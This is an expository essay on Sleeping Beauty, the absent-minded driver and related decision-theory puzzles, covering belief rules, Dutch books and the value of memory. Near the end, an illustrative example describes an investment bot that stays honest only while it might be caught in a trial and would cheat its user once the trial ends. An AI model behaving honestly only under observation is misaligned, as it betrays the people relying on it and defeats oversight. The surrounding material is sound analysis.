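On Sunday, researchers explain the rules to Beauty, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every waking seems the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Adam Elga made the Sleeping Beauty puzzle well known among philosophers in 2000, but Piccione and Rubinstein had already used its structure in 1997. In their example, a chance move goes left or right with equal probability. The agent reaches a certain information set once after left, and after right it reaches that set a second time if it continues. An agent that always continues is in Beauty's position, with left as heads and right as tails.

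Unlike Beauty, who cannot affect how often she wakes, the driver affects how many intersections he reaches through his choice of p. Once p is fixed, though, his question about where he is has the same form as hers.

### Two rules for belief

Suppose an agent follows some strategy and finds itself in an information set I. Let P(h) be the probability, judged from the start, of reaching a decision point h in I. Thirding, which Piccione and Rubinstein call consistency, gives h the probability

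P(h) / [the sum of P(h′) over every decision point h′ in I].

Double halving, their Z-consistency, starts from complete courses of events. Let P(z) be the probability of a complete course of events z, and let n(z) be the number of times z visits I. The probability of being at h is then

[the sum of P(z)/n(z) over every z that passes through h] / [the sum of P(z) over every z that visits I].

A driver who tosses a fair coin at each intersection (p = 1/2) always reaches the first and reaches the second half the time, so thirding puts his chance of being at the first at 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Under double halving, the trips that end in the disastrous area have a total probability of 1/2, all of which goes to the first intersection. The longer trips also total 1/2, and half of that goes to the first intersection, so his chance of being there is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

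Thirding gives each of Beauty's three possible wakings a probability of 1/3. Double halving gives 1/2 to the waking after heads and 1/4 to each of the two wakings after tails.

If no course of events visits I more than once, n(z) is always 1 and both rules reduce to Bayes' formula, the standard rule for updating on evidence. Under absentmindedness, the denominator for thirding can be greater than 1 (it is 3/2 for the driver with the fair coin), so it can't be the probability of reaching I. Piccione and Rubinstein warn that in such cases the resemblance to Bayes' formula is only notational.

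### The case for each rule

The simplest argument for thirding is that if the researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings follow heads. Halfers can accept this and reply that the coin lands heads in about half of the experiments, so thirders need a reason to count wakings rather than experiments.

Elga tries to reach 1/3 without appealing to frequencies. The researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since they wake Beauty on Monday either way. If she learned it was Monday, she would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, so she should give heads 1/2. Before learning the day, she should therefore find a Monday waking after heads and a Monday waking after tails equally likely. Given tails, she also has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. All three wakings are then equally likely, so she should give heads 1/3.

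A double halfer agrees that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 once she learns it is Monday but, because he rejects conditionalization, denies that this determines what she should believe before she learns it. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends David Lewis's answer of 2/3 for Monday. Zhang argues that Elga's 1/2 depends on Beauty knowing that the toss is still to come, which she doesn't know if the researchers tossed the coin on Sunday.

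The main argument for keeping the probability of heads at 1/2 is that Beauty learns nothing relevant when she wakes. She was certain on Sunday that she would wake at least once, and updating on something already certain doesn't change any probability. Zhang adds that updating on the fact that she wakes could bring her to 1/3 only if waking were less likely after heads than it is overall, but she is certain to wake whichever way the coin lands.

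Thirders reply that she learns something more specific, that she is awake *now*. Piccione and Rubinstein show how this could work by combining the two results of the chance move with two possible times and giving each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. An agent in the information set can rule out the combination of left and the later time, which leaves three equally likely combinations. Milano also argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that thirding fits a standard Bayesian framework once the problem is represented correctly.

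Beauty could never have observed the combination she is supposed to rule out, because she would have been asleep. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) avoids this difficulty by introducing an outsider, Prince Probability, who may or may not meet Beauty awake. If he does, he lowers his probability for heads to 1/3. For example, if he visits on one of the two days at random, he finds her awake half the time after heads and every time after tails. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) uses the same prince to argue against halfers who would change the updating rule.

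A halfer can answer that the prince might have found her asleep, so he has learned something that she has not. This is a fair reply, but it has the awkward result that the two can tell each other everything they know and still disagree about the coin.

### The four combinations on the road

Each rule for belief can be combined with either rule for choice. For each combination, the table shows the driver's resulting value of p, what he thinks the trip is worth when he is at an intersection, and what that p is worth at the start.

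| Rule for choice | Rule for belief | p | Value at an intersection | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Thirding | 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Evidential | Double halving | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Evidential | Thirding | about 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Causal | Double halving | about 0.74 | 1.49 | 1.32 |

The driver ranks the evidential values highest. Exiting and continuing look equally good on the present visit only at the causal values.

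To find the value for a causal driver who uses double halving, suppose that he continues with probability p at the other visit. His chance of being at the first intersection is 1 − p/2. Exiting now pays 4 if he is at the second intersection and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4 × p/2 = 2p. Continuing now is worth 4 − 3p from the first intersection and 1 from the second, or

(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) + p/2 = 4 − 4.5p + 1.5p².

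The two are equal when 3p² − 13p + 8 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is p = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. He would rather continue when p is below this value and exit when it is above.

This driver probably cannot settle on 0.743. The calculation assumes that he values a coin by its known chances, which a double halfer at the first intersection doesn't do. The formulas in Schwarz's 2008 draft take this into account. On these formulas, tossing the 0.743 coin is worth only 1.32 to him, while exiting for certain and continuing for certain are each worth 1.49. No coin is then stable, and 0.743 is only the point at which he switches from continuing for certain to exiting for certain.

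### Why the trip seems worth more on the road

A thirder who plans to use p = 2/3 values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 at an intersection. Both values are correct averages, the first over trips and the second over intersections. Of nine typical trips, three end in the disastrous area after one intersection, two end at home after two, and four end at the motel after two. The total payoff is 12, which is 4/3 per trip. These trips include 15 intersections. If he writes down the trip's final payoff at each one, the entries add up to 24, which is 8/5 per intersection.

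*On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness* (Grove and Halpern 1997) argues that, under absentmindedness, the value of a game to a player in the middle of it is not well defined. As Piccione and Rubinstein report in their reply, Grove and Halpern consider pairs, each consisting of a complete trip and an intersection on it. There are two natural ways to assign probabilities to these pairs. One gives every pair its trip's full probability and then rescales so that the total is 1, which results in thirding and a value of 8/5. The other divides each trip's probability among its pairs, which results in double halving and leaves the value at 4/3.

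The second method removes the jump for any fixed strategy. But it isn't enough to keep the driver to his plan, because a causal driver with the same belief would still want to continue for certain.

The figure of 8/5 is also a poor guide to what the driver should accept for giving up the trip. Suppose someone offers him 1.5 to stop at any intersection he reaches. If he expects to refuse every time, he values going on at 8/5, which is more than 1.5, so he refuses. If he always accepted, he would stop at the first intersection and get 1.5 on every trip, which is more than the 4/3 he averages by refusing.

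### The forgetful passenger

Aumann and colleagues use the example of a passenger to separate the change in belief from the driver's choice. The passenger's car exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. Someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of that is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average and he should refuse it.

At an intersection, a thirder assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second. He therefore puts his chance of passing both exits at 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and expects the ticket to gain $3.33 on average. So he buys it, although he was already certain at the start that he would reach an intersection and want to buy it.

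The passenger is not making a mistake. If he buys a ticket at every intersection, he has three possible results:

| End of the trip | Probability | Tickets | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 1/2 | 1 | −$30 |
| Second exit | 1/4 | 2 | −$60 |
| Passes both | 1/4 | 2 | +$140 |

Buying a ticket at each intersection he reaches gains him $5 per trip on average. A ticket loses $5 on average at the first intersection, just as it does at the start, but it gains $20 at the second, which he reaches half the time. He would do best to buy only at the second, but he can't tell the intersections apart, and buying at both is better than buying at neither.

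Aumann and colleagues also use the ticket to argue for thirding. A passenger who always buys breaks even at $33.33, and they reason that he must also find this price fair when he is at an intersection. This requires his chance of passing both exits to be 1/3, which follows from the thirder's probabilities. But the requirement holds only if he values the present ticket on its own. An evidential double halfer, who puts his chance of being at the first intersection at 3/4, also breaks even at $33.33 if he counts every ticket he buys on the trip.

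Double halving doesn't prevent every foreseeable change of belief either. Aumann and colleagues describe a second case, with forgetting but no absentmindedness, in which the passenger's probability for one destination starts at 1/3 and is certain to become 1/2. The two rules agree without absentmindedness, so a double halfer's belief changes in the same way.

### A losing bet for a causal halfer

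Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about which rule is right, but they point out that double halving exposes an agent to "a sort of 'money pump'". For example, at every waking, someone offers Beauty a bet that gains $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A causal halfer considers only the present bet, which is worth 1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 1 = $0.05 to her, so she accepts. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2. Over the whole experiment, she loses an average of $0.45 (1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 2 = −0.45).

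An evidential halfer makes this second calculation when she wakes, because she can infer from accepting now that she accepts at every waking, so she refuses the bet. A thirder also refuses, since to her the present bet alone is worth 1/3 × $1.10 − 2/3 × $1, or −$0.30. The example therefore counts against double halving only for an agent who also reasons causally.

This is a bad bet on average, but Beauty still comes out ahead if the coin lands heads. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, turned the halfer's bad bet into a Dutch book by adding a fair bet, offered on Sunday, that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each waking, Beauty can take another bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails, which looks fair to a causal halfer. After heads, she loses 15 and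 wins 10. After tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice. She loses 5 overall either way, and a tiny bonus on each bet would give her a reason to accept them.

A bookmaker can construct a similar book against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty takes a fair bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. On Monday, she takes one that wins 10 on tails and loses 20 on heads, which is fair if tails has a probability of 2/3. She again loses 5 either way. But the bookmaker must offer the second bet only on Monday, so he needs information that Beauty lacks. If she knows his method, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, return to a probability of 1/2 for heads, and decline. Hitchcock's own book needs no such information, because a bookmaker who slept, woke and forgot along with Beauty could still carry it out.

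### Which combinations lose

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, defend Hitchcock against earlier critics but raise a different objection, that an evidential halfer refuses his waking bet because she values it at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5. They therefore propose a new Dutch book, in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the bet. She takes that bet only once, so evidential and causal reasoning agree about it. A halfer who follows Lewis now gives heads a probability of 2/3 and accepts a bet that she would have thought unfair on Sunday. A double halfer still gives heads 1/2 and has no reason to take it.

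An evidential thirder, who gives a stake on tails four times the weight of one on heads, is also vulnerable to a Dutch book. Briggs constructed one in which the waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails, which the thirder considers fair.

| Sunday bet (heads / tails) | Later bet (heads / tails) | Total (heads / tails) | Who accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 / +15 | +10 / −10, at every waking | −5 / −5 | Causal halfers |
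| −15 / +15 | +10 / −20, once she knows it is Monday | −5 / −5 | Halfers who follow Lewis |
| +15 / −15 | −20 / +5, at every waking | −5 / −5 | Evidential thirders |

Causal thirders and evidential double halfers avoid all three Dutch books. The bets therefore count against some combinations of belief and decision theory, but they give no reason to prefer thirding to double halving.

### When a good result supports a belief

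A single bet may happen to favour one rule, so a stronger argument would cover a whole class of problems. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives one for *additive games*, in which Beauty's actions don't change how often she wakes or what she knows at later wakings, and each action adds its own amount to her payoff regardless of what she does at other wakings. Conitzer proves that in these games a causal thirder always gets the highest expected payoff as judged before the game, while a causal halfer sometimes does not.

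The proof works because a causal thirder weights each waking in an information set by the prior probability of the coin result that leads to it, and each waking contributes to the expected total in the same proportion. For example, suppose Beauty presses Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 3 after heads, Right pays 2 after tails, and the wrong button pays nothing. A causal halfer values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, so she presses Left. A causal thirder values Left at 1 and Right at 4/3, so she presses Right. Over the whole experiment, the expected total is 1.5 from always pressing Left and 2 from always pressing Right, because Right pays twice after tails.

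The driver's problem is not additive, because his first choice determines whether he makes a second. This is one reason a causal thirder on the road can confirm that a plan is good but can't be sure of finding a good one.

Outside additive games, a correct belief can lead to a bad result. In 2013 James Shaw described a game in which causal thirders earn $200 although they could have averaged $250, and he took this to favour halfing. Conitzer answers with a game that has no coin, in which Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it every time.

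If Beauty is sure that she makes the same choice on both other days, pressing Right today gains her $100, whichever choice that is. A causal reasoner therefore presses Right, and since all three days are alike, she presses it every time and gets $100 instead of $200. Nobody disputes that she should assign each day a probability of 1/3.

A belief can even have the best results without being correct. Suppose Beauty plays this game with a probability of 99 per cent, and otherwise a simpler one that pays $100 each time she presses Left. If she mistakenly reverses the two probabilities, she presses Left every time and does better on average than if she had them right.

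### A Dutch book against evidential reasoners

Evidential halfers avoid Hitchcock's Dutch book, but not one that Conitzer found. In Conitzer's, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

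On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins 22 if the second coin lands "grey" and loses 20 if it lands "opposite". In a white or black room, but not in the grey room, she can take a bet that loses 24 on "grey" and wins 9 on "opposite".

| Second coin | Sunday bet | White and black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24, once | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9, twice | −2 |

The Sunday bet is favourable on its own. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. There are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. "Opposite" is true in the last two, so its probability is 2/3. Halfers and thirders agree about this because she never sees the same colour twice.

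A causal reasoner values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. An evidential reasoner thinks that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one, since the two situations are alike in every relevant way. She would then win 18 in total after "opposite", so she values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4 and accepts. She also accepts in a black room, and loses 2 however the coins land.

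She goes wrong because she counts what the bet wins in the black room but not what it loses there. It loses in a black room only when grey follows black, and seeing white has ruled that out. Conitzer suggests that an evidential halfer makes two errors that usually cancel. She counts her action at several visits, and she gives too little weight to courses of events with several visits. Here she counts her action twice, but her belief contains no error to cancel the double counting.

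An evidential reasoner can avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If Kim is kind to someone standing on her left, we don't conclude that she is kind only to people on her left.

The problem doesn't require forgetting either. Conitzer replaces the white and black wakings with two people who reason alike and share a bank account, and they lose money for the same reason.

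### Replies since 2023

Tewolde and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers still disagree about what to believe, but now better understand how each belief can be combined with a theory of choice. Some newer work is again about the bets.

Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to the assumption that Beauty should maximise her expected winnings. If she can stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds, she maximises them by staking everything on tails each time, so one heads leaves her with nothing. Abramowitz instead has her maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth (the Kelly criterion). Her best policy is then to stake nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails at every waking. A thirder who considers one waking at a time chooses the same stake, and Abramowitz proves that she cannot be Dutch-booked. A halfer who considers one waking at a time still can be.

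This changes less than it seems to, because maximising growth means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Successive bets add to that logarithm, so the game is additive in Conitzer's sense, with logarithms as the payoffs. Abramowitz's halfer also reasons causally. In the Dutch book against her, each waking bet increases her wealth by half after heads and reduces it by almost a third after tails. If she counted the tails loss at both wakings, as an evidential halfer does, she would refuse the bet.

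Zhang defends halving by rejecting causal decision theory for Beauty. One reason is that causal reasoning normally holds fixed things that have already happened, but on Monday Beauty hasn't yet made her Tuesday decision. This reason seems weak, since a causal reasoner can also hold fixed a future choice that she doesn't influence. Zhang also imagines 100 wakings after tails, where a causal halfer loses more the more often she accepts the bet. That is a good reason not to be a causal halfer, but a causal thirder would refuse the bet. The evidential halfer Zhang recommends is also still vulnerable to Conitzer's Dutch book.

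### Whether bets can settle the belief

An agent's bets depend on both her beliefs and how she thinks her choices are connected. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer accept the same bets on Beauty's coin, so we can't tell from their bets which of them has the right belief until we settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

Some halfers also deny that being vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, makes them irrational. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues for this view and compares the halfer's situation to Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers expect to end up poorer than one-boxers but still think their choice is rational. A halfer may add that, once awake, she should maximise her expected payoff by her present beliefs, even if a different policy looked best on Sunday.

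Conitzer describes a Beauty whose belief can be inferred directly from her bets. She cares only about the next few moments, and she gets her winnings at once, in chocolate. What she does at other wakings is therefore irrelevant to her, so causal and evidential reasoning agree. If someone offers her slightly better than even odds on heads, she accepts if she is a halfer and refuses if she is a thirder. But her bet doesn't show whether her belief is right, because she no longer has a total across wakings by which to judge it.

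## Beliefs that depend on the choice they guide, and what coins and memory change

Beauty's bets don't affect how often she wakes, so she can work out what to believe when she wakes without first deciding how to bet. But the driver's belief about which intersection he is at depends on his choice. If he continues with probability p, a thirder puts his chance of being at the first intersection at 1/(1 + p), and a double halfer puts it at 1 − p/2. If he reasons causally, he also needs that belief to choose p. Savage's theory rules out this circularity by assumption.

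In a 2008 draft, Schwarz describes the problem as a loop. To find the best coin, the driver has to know which coin he would pick at an intersection. To know that, he has to go through his own reasoning, which starts with a search for the best coin.

He could try to break the loop by choosing what is best on average, given that he doesn't know what he would do. Suppose he is a thirder and treats every probability of continuing at the other intersection, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. On average, continuing for certain is then worth about 0.93 more than exiting, so he continues. But now he knows that this reasoning leads him to continue, and he would reason the same way at the other intersection. If he continues there too, exiting here is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, so exiting is better. Schwarz makes the same point about a double halfer, who can foresee what he would choose in ignorance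 and then no longer finds that choice best.

A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* would remove the driver's belief about which intersection he is at. The commenter holds that an event must be definitely true or false of each trip. "I am at the first intersection and not at the second" fails this test, because on some trips the driver reaches both. The only proper event is that he is at one or the other, which was certain from the start, so he has nothing to update on. This removes the circle, but if the driver were about to read a sign giving the intersection's number, it is hard to believe that he could have no expectation about what he would read.

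### Death in Damascus

In the classic problem Death in Damascus, a man's belief also depends on his choice. In Schwarz's version, Death is very good at predicting where people will be, and he is waiting where he has predicted the man will be tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Whichever city he chooses, his decision is evidence that Death is there, so he would rather be in the other. Schwarz calls a decision problem *unstable* if deciding on one option inevitably makes another preferable.

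Suppose Death never makes a mistake and the man is 60 per cent sure he will go to Aleppo. He then expects to survive with probability 0.6 in Damascus and 0.4 in Aleppo, so he has a reason to stay and should become less sure that he will leave. At 50 per cent, neither city looks better, and he has no further reason to change his beliefs. This is an equilibrium, and Schwarz says every decision problem has one. If the man has a fair coin that Death can't predict, he can decide by tossing it and survive half the time.

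Without a coin, this man dies whichever city he picks, so he would have gained nothing by making a plan. The driver, by contrast, has one plan worth 1 and another worth 0, so his instability can leave him worse off.

### The driver without a coin

Suppose a driver who follows causal decision theory has no way to randomise. If he expects to continue at the other intersection, exiting here is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he expects to exit there, exiting here is worth 0 and continuing is worth 4. Thirders and double halfers get the same figures because their rules agree when p is 0 or 1.

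So neither choice is stable, although he could see at the bar that always continuing is better than always exiting. Comparing how unstable the two choices are might recover this answer. Schwarz's draft raises the idea of grading options by their stability but doesn't settle on a measure. A simple one is how much the driver would expect to gain by switching after he has decided. The expected gain is 1 if he had decided to continue and 4 if he had decided to exit, so continuing is less unstable.

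This measure doesn't always favour the better plan. Suppose the first exit is worth 1.5 instead of 0. Always exiting is now the better plan, since it yields 1.5 and always continuing yields 1. After deciding to exit, the driver would expect to gain 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 by continuing. After deciding to continue, he would value exiting at 1/2 × 1.5 + 1/2 × 4 = 2.75 and expect to gain 2.75 − 1 = 1.75 by exiting. The measure still favours continuing, because the expected gain from switching is smaller.

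Aumann, Hart and Perry set aside the case without coins. Piccione and Rubinstein object to this, and Schwarz agrees with them in a footnote. Improvising a coin, as a driver probably could from the last digit of the number plate in front of him, changes his options and doesn't tell us what he should do without one. A deterministic program with no random input couldn't improvise one. The case seems worth keeping, because the better plan is obvious and causal reasoning at the intersection can't settle on it.

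### The fixed point at 2/3

With coins, the driver can find a belief and a choice that are consistent with each other. If he expects to use the 2/3 coin at the other intersection, exiting and continuing here are both worth 1.6, so using the coin here is as good as any other choice. If he expected to continue there with probability 0.6, continuing here would be worth 1.75 and exiting 1.5. If he expected to continue there with probability 0.7, exiting here would be worth 1.65 and continuing 1.53. A driver who gradually shifts his expectation towards whichever action looks better therefore ends up at 2/3, much as the man in Damascus ends up at 1/2.

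At this point, *every* coin is worth 1.6, and so is continuing or exiting without tossing anything. The driver's calculation therefore gives him no reason to choose 2/3 or to depart from it. Schwarz adds that this indifference threatens the belief it depends on, which is that the driver would use the 2/3 coin at the other intersection. He would be just as indifferent there, so it is unclear how he can be sure which coin he would use. Unless his doubts happen to balance, continuing or exiting for certain will look better than the 2/3 coin.

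Aumann, Hart and Perry can answer that a driver who chose the 2/3 coin at the bar expects to use it at the other intersection because that is his plan, and that he needs no further reason to use it here.

This kind of indifference is also common in game theory. Whenever a player randomises in equilibrium, each action she might take is equally good for her, given what the others do. So the driver's difficulty has little to do with forgetting, though being common doesn't make it less of a difficulty.

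A third reply is that rational deliberation should end in such an equilibrium. Arbital describes the rule, with some scepticism, as finding a policy that makes all policies look equally good if you assume you follow it, and then following it. Schwarz's discussion of Damascus suggests a better reason, which is that deciding to toss the coin doesn't undermine itself. If the driver is indifferent and continues, he learns that he is someone who continues, and exiting then looks better. The 2/3 coin is the only option he can choose without gaining a reason to regret it. A causal driver can accept this argument, since his choice changes only what he believes about the other intersection. But it adds a second requirement to maximising expected payoff, since all the options had the same expected payoff.

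An equilibrium in the driver's beliefs also doesn't amount to a way of acting. Suppose he has no coin and knows that he will do the same thing at both intersections, but is unsure what, and gives a probability of 2/3 to continuing. A thirder then assigns 1/5 to being at the first intersection as someone who exits, 2/5 to being there as someone who continues, and 2/5 to being at the second. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 1/5 × 4 + 4/5 × 1 = 1.6. His beliefs are therefore in equilibrium at the same probability as if he had the 2/3 coin. But if his confidence is accurate, he continues at both intersections on two trips in three and takes the first exit on the rest, for an average payoff of 2/3. That is half of what he would get with the coin, and less than he would get by always continuing.

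### Instability that a coin does not cure

The 2/3 coin is stable for a causal thirder, but a causal double halfer may have no stable coin, because his beliefs make tossing a coin less attractive than it should be.

In Schwarz's example only home has any value, with a payoff of 1. Let b be the probability of continuing that the driver expects to use, and let B be the one he is now considering. A double halfer's chance of being at the second intersection is b/2. If he is there, tossing the B coin gets him home with probability 1 − B. If he is at the first, he needs to continue now and exit next time. The exit has probability 1 − b, but he gives the present toss only a probability of B/(2 − B) of landing on "continue". The value of the B coin is therefore

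(1 − b/2)(1 − b) × B/(2 − B) + (b/2)(1 − B).

For a fair coin, B/(2 − B) is 1/3 instead of 1/2. It is less than B except at B = 0 and B = 1, and its curve bends upwards. So the whole expression is highest at B = 0 or B = 1, whatever b is. This means some choice without a coin always looks better than tossing one.

Tossing a coin is worse than either certain choice even when the two are equally good. They tie when b = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, where each is worth 0.29 and tossing the 0.59 coin is worth only 0.24. An equilibrium of belief still exists for a driver who is unsure which certain choice he will make. If he gives a probability of 2/3 to continuing throughout, continuing and exiting are each worth 1/3. But if he decides by tossing a 2/3 coin, he has to expect independent tosses, which changes his beliefs and makes exiting look better again.

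This is a problem for the idea that causal decision theorists can always escape instability by randomising. The problem is less general than it may seem, because it arises for a driver who combines causal reasoning with double halving, a combination that also leads Beauty to accept losing bets.

### Why only absentmindedness makes a coin valuable

Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof of Isbell's result that an agent planning alone needs a coin only if there is absentmindedness.

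Suppose no course of events passes through the same information set twice. Pick one information set and hold the agent's behaviour everywhere else fixed. Each course of events includes at most one choice from this set, so the expected payoff is a constant plus an average of one number per action, weighted by the probability of each action. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the agent can put all the probability on the best action without lowering its expected payoff. Doing this for each information set in turn gives a strategy that never randomises and does at least as well as the original.

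The argument fails for the driver because a long trip includes two choices from one information set. His payoff therefore contains p², so it can peak at a value of p between 0 and 1.

For the other direction, suppose some course of events passes through an information set twice. The tree then contains an ending that the agent can reach only by taking one action on one visit and a different action on another. Give this ending a payoff of 1 and every other ending 0. An agent that doesn't randomise takes the same action on every visit, so it never reaches this ending, but an agent that gives every action positive probability sometimes does.

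This shows that for every tree with absentmindedness, some payoffs make a coin valuable, though others don't. If the motel is worth m to the driver instead of 1, his expected payoff is 4p − (4 − m)p², which peaks below p = 1 only if m is less than 2. So if the motel is worth at least half as much as home, he gains nothing by tossing a coin.

### What small aids are worth

The driver's best plan is worth 1 without any aid, 4/3 with a coin to toss at each intersection, and more with other aids.

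Suppose a fair coin decides which intersection gets a sign marked A and which gets one marked B. The driver knows this but doesn't know the order, so seeing a sign gives him no information about where he is. He can still plan to continue at B and exit at A. He then ends in the disastrous area if A comes first and gets home if B comes first, so the plan is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. This is also the payoff of the better equilibrium in Gilboa's game between two agents. No trip now passes through the same information set twice, so by Isbell's result the driver can't improve on this by tossing a coin to choose.

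The signs help because they make his two actions differ every time, while independent tosses often come out the same. No aid that treats the two intersections alike can give him an expected payoff above 2. Suppose the aid gives him an instruction for each intersection, even if he never reaches the second. Let x be the chance that the instructions are to continue at the first and exit at the second. By symmetry, x is also the chance of the reverse, so x is at most 1/2. Otherwise, he has the same instruction at both, which yields at most 1. His expected payoff is therefore at most 4x + (1 − 2x) = 1 + 2x, which can't exceed 2.

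A driver who can remember a single bit, a yes or a no, gets the full 4. He sets it to "no" at the bar, changes it to "yes" when he passes an intersection, and exits if he finds it at "yes".

| What the driver has | Best strategy | Chance of getting home | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Always continue | 0 | 1 |
| A coin to toss at each intersection | Continue with probability 2/3 | 2/9 | 4/3 |
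| Signs A and B in random order | Continue at B, exit at A | 1/2 | 2 |
| One remembered bit | Continue once, then exit | 1 | 4 |

A reader's comment on a 2010 blog post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, shows how similar the last two rows are. In the comment, the driver keeps a coin in the car and turns it over at each intersection instead of tossing it. If the coin starts on a random side, its two sides work like the signs, and he gets home half the time. If he chooses the starting side at the bar, the coin is a one-bit memory, and he always gets home. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out this kind of outside aid.

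Even an unreliable memory can be worth more than a coin. Suppose that at the second intersection the driver remembers the first with probability r and otherwise can't tell where he is. He exits when he remembers and continues with probability p when he doesn't. His expected payoff is

4pr + (1 − r)p(4 − 3p) = 4p − 3(1 − r)p².

If r is 1/3, the best p is 1 and he gets 2, the same as he would get from the signs. For any higher r, he should still continue whenever he is unsure, and he gets 1 + 3r. If his memory works half the time, for example, he gets 2.5, and using a coin would not increase that.

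### The value of recall in other problems

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the payoff an agent gets with perfect recall divided by the payoff it gets without it. An agent with perfect recall remembers everything it once knew or did, but learns nothing about chance events it never observed. The driver would get home every time with perfect recall, so the ratio is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3. This ratio depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 1 to every payoff would leave the driver's problem unchanged but lower the ratio to 5 ÷ (7/3), or about 2.1.

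Berker and colleagues prove that if a problem contains neither absentmindedness nor chance events, a lone agent who plays optimally does as well as it would without forgetting. Such an agent can pick the ending it wants and plan each action on the way there. The plan never requires two different actions at one information set, and no chance event can take the agent to a different ending. For example, the woman who forgets her first turn can still plan to go left and then right.

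For problems with absentmindedness but no chance events, they bound the loss using the agent's highest probability of reaching its favourite ending. The agent achieves this by choosing each action with probability equal to its share of the actions on the route. The driver's route home consists of one "continue" and one "exit", so a fair coin gets him there with probability 1/4, and the value of recall can't exceed 4. The actual value is lower because a driver who aims for home sometimes ends up at the motel, which is also worth something.

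In other problems the loss reaches the bound. In one of their examples, an agent must play left in the first half of an even number n of rounds and right in the second half. It gets 1 if every move is correct and 0 otherwise, and it forgets everything after each round. Its best strategy is to toss a fair coin every round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten rounds, its expected payoff would be 1,024 times higher if it could remember.

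When chance events are involved, forgetting can hurt an agent even without absentmindedness. In another example, a chance event has n equally likely results, and the agent has to name the result twice to win. It sees the result before its first answer but has forgotten it by the second, when it can only guess. It therefore wins with probability 1/n, and memory would make it n times as likely to win. Isbell's result implies that tossing a coin would not help this agent. Berker and colleagues also combine the two bounds for problems with both absentmindedness and chance events, though the exact value of recall is hard to compute in general.

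Perfect recall can't lower the best payoff a lone agent can achieve, since the agent can ignore what it remembers. But it can lower the payoff of an agent that only looks for a *stable* strategy. In one example, an agent that forgets its first move has only one stable strategy, always going left, with a payoff of 1. If it remembers that move, it can also settle on going right at first, for a payoff close to 0, while planning to play badly if it ever went left. The bad plan keeps it from going left, and since it never goes left, it doesn't correct the plan.

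When a second player is involved, memory can hurt even under optimal play. Suppose Alice is considering giving her money to an investment bot after a free trial. If the bot cheats during the trial, the game ends and she gets a small compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it keeps her money. A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over behaves honestly throughout, because if it cheated, it would probably be caught during the trial. Alice therefore trusts it, and both gain. A bot with perfect recall would behave honestly during the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest, so both end up worse off than with the forgetful bot.

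## When local reasoning finds the best plan

An agent that settles on a stable strategy may do worse than it would have under the best available plan. How likely this is depends on whether the agent considers changing its whole plan, its behaviour at one information set, or only its present action.

A strategy is an *equilibrium* if the agent has no reason to change what it does at any information set it reaches. Building on Piccione and Rubinstein, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2022 that every planning-optimal strategy is an equilibrium for an evidential agent who uses double halving, and that every equilibrium for that agent is also one for a causal agent who uses thirding. Neither converse is true. Tewolde and colleagues proved both implications again in 2023.

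### From the whole plan to one information set

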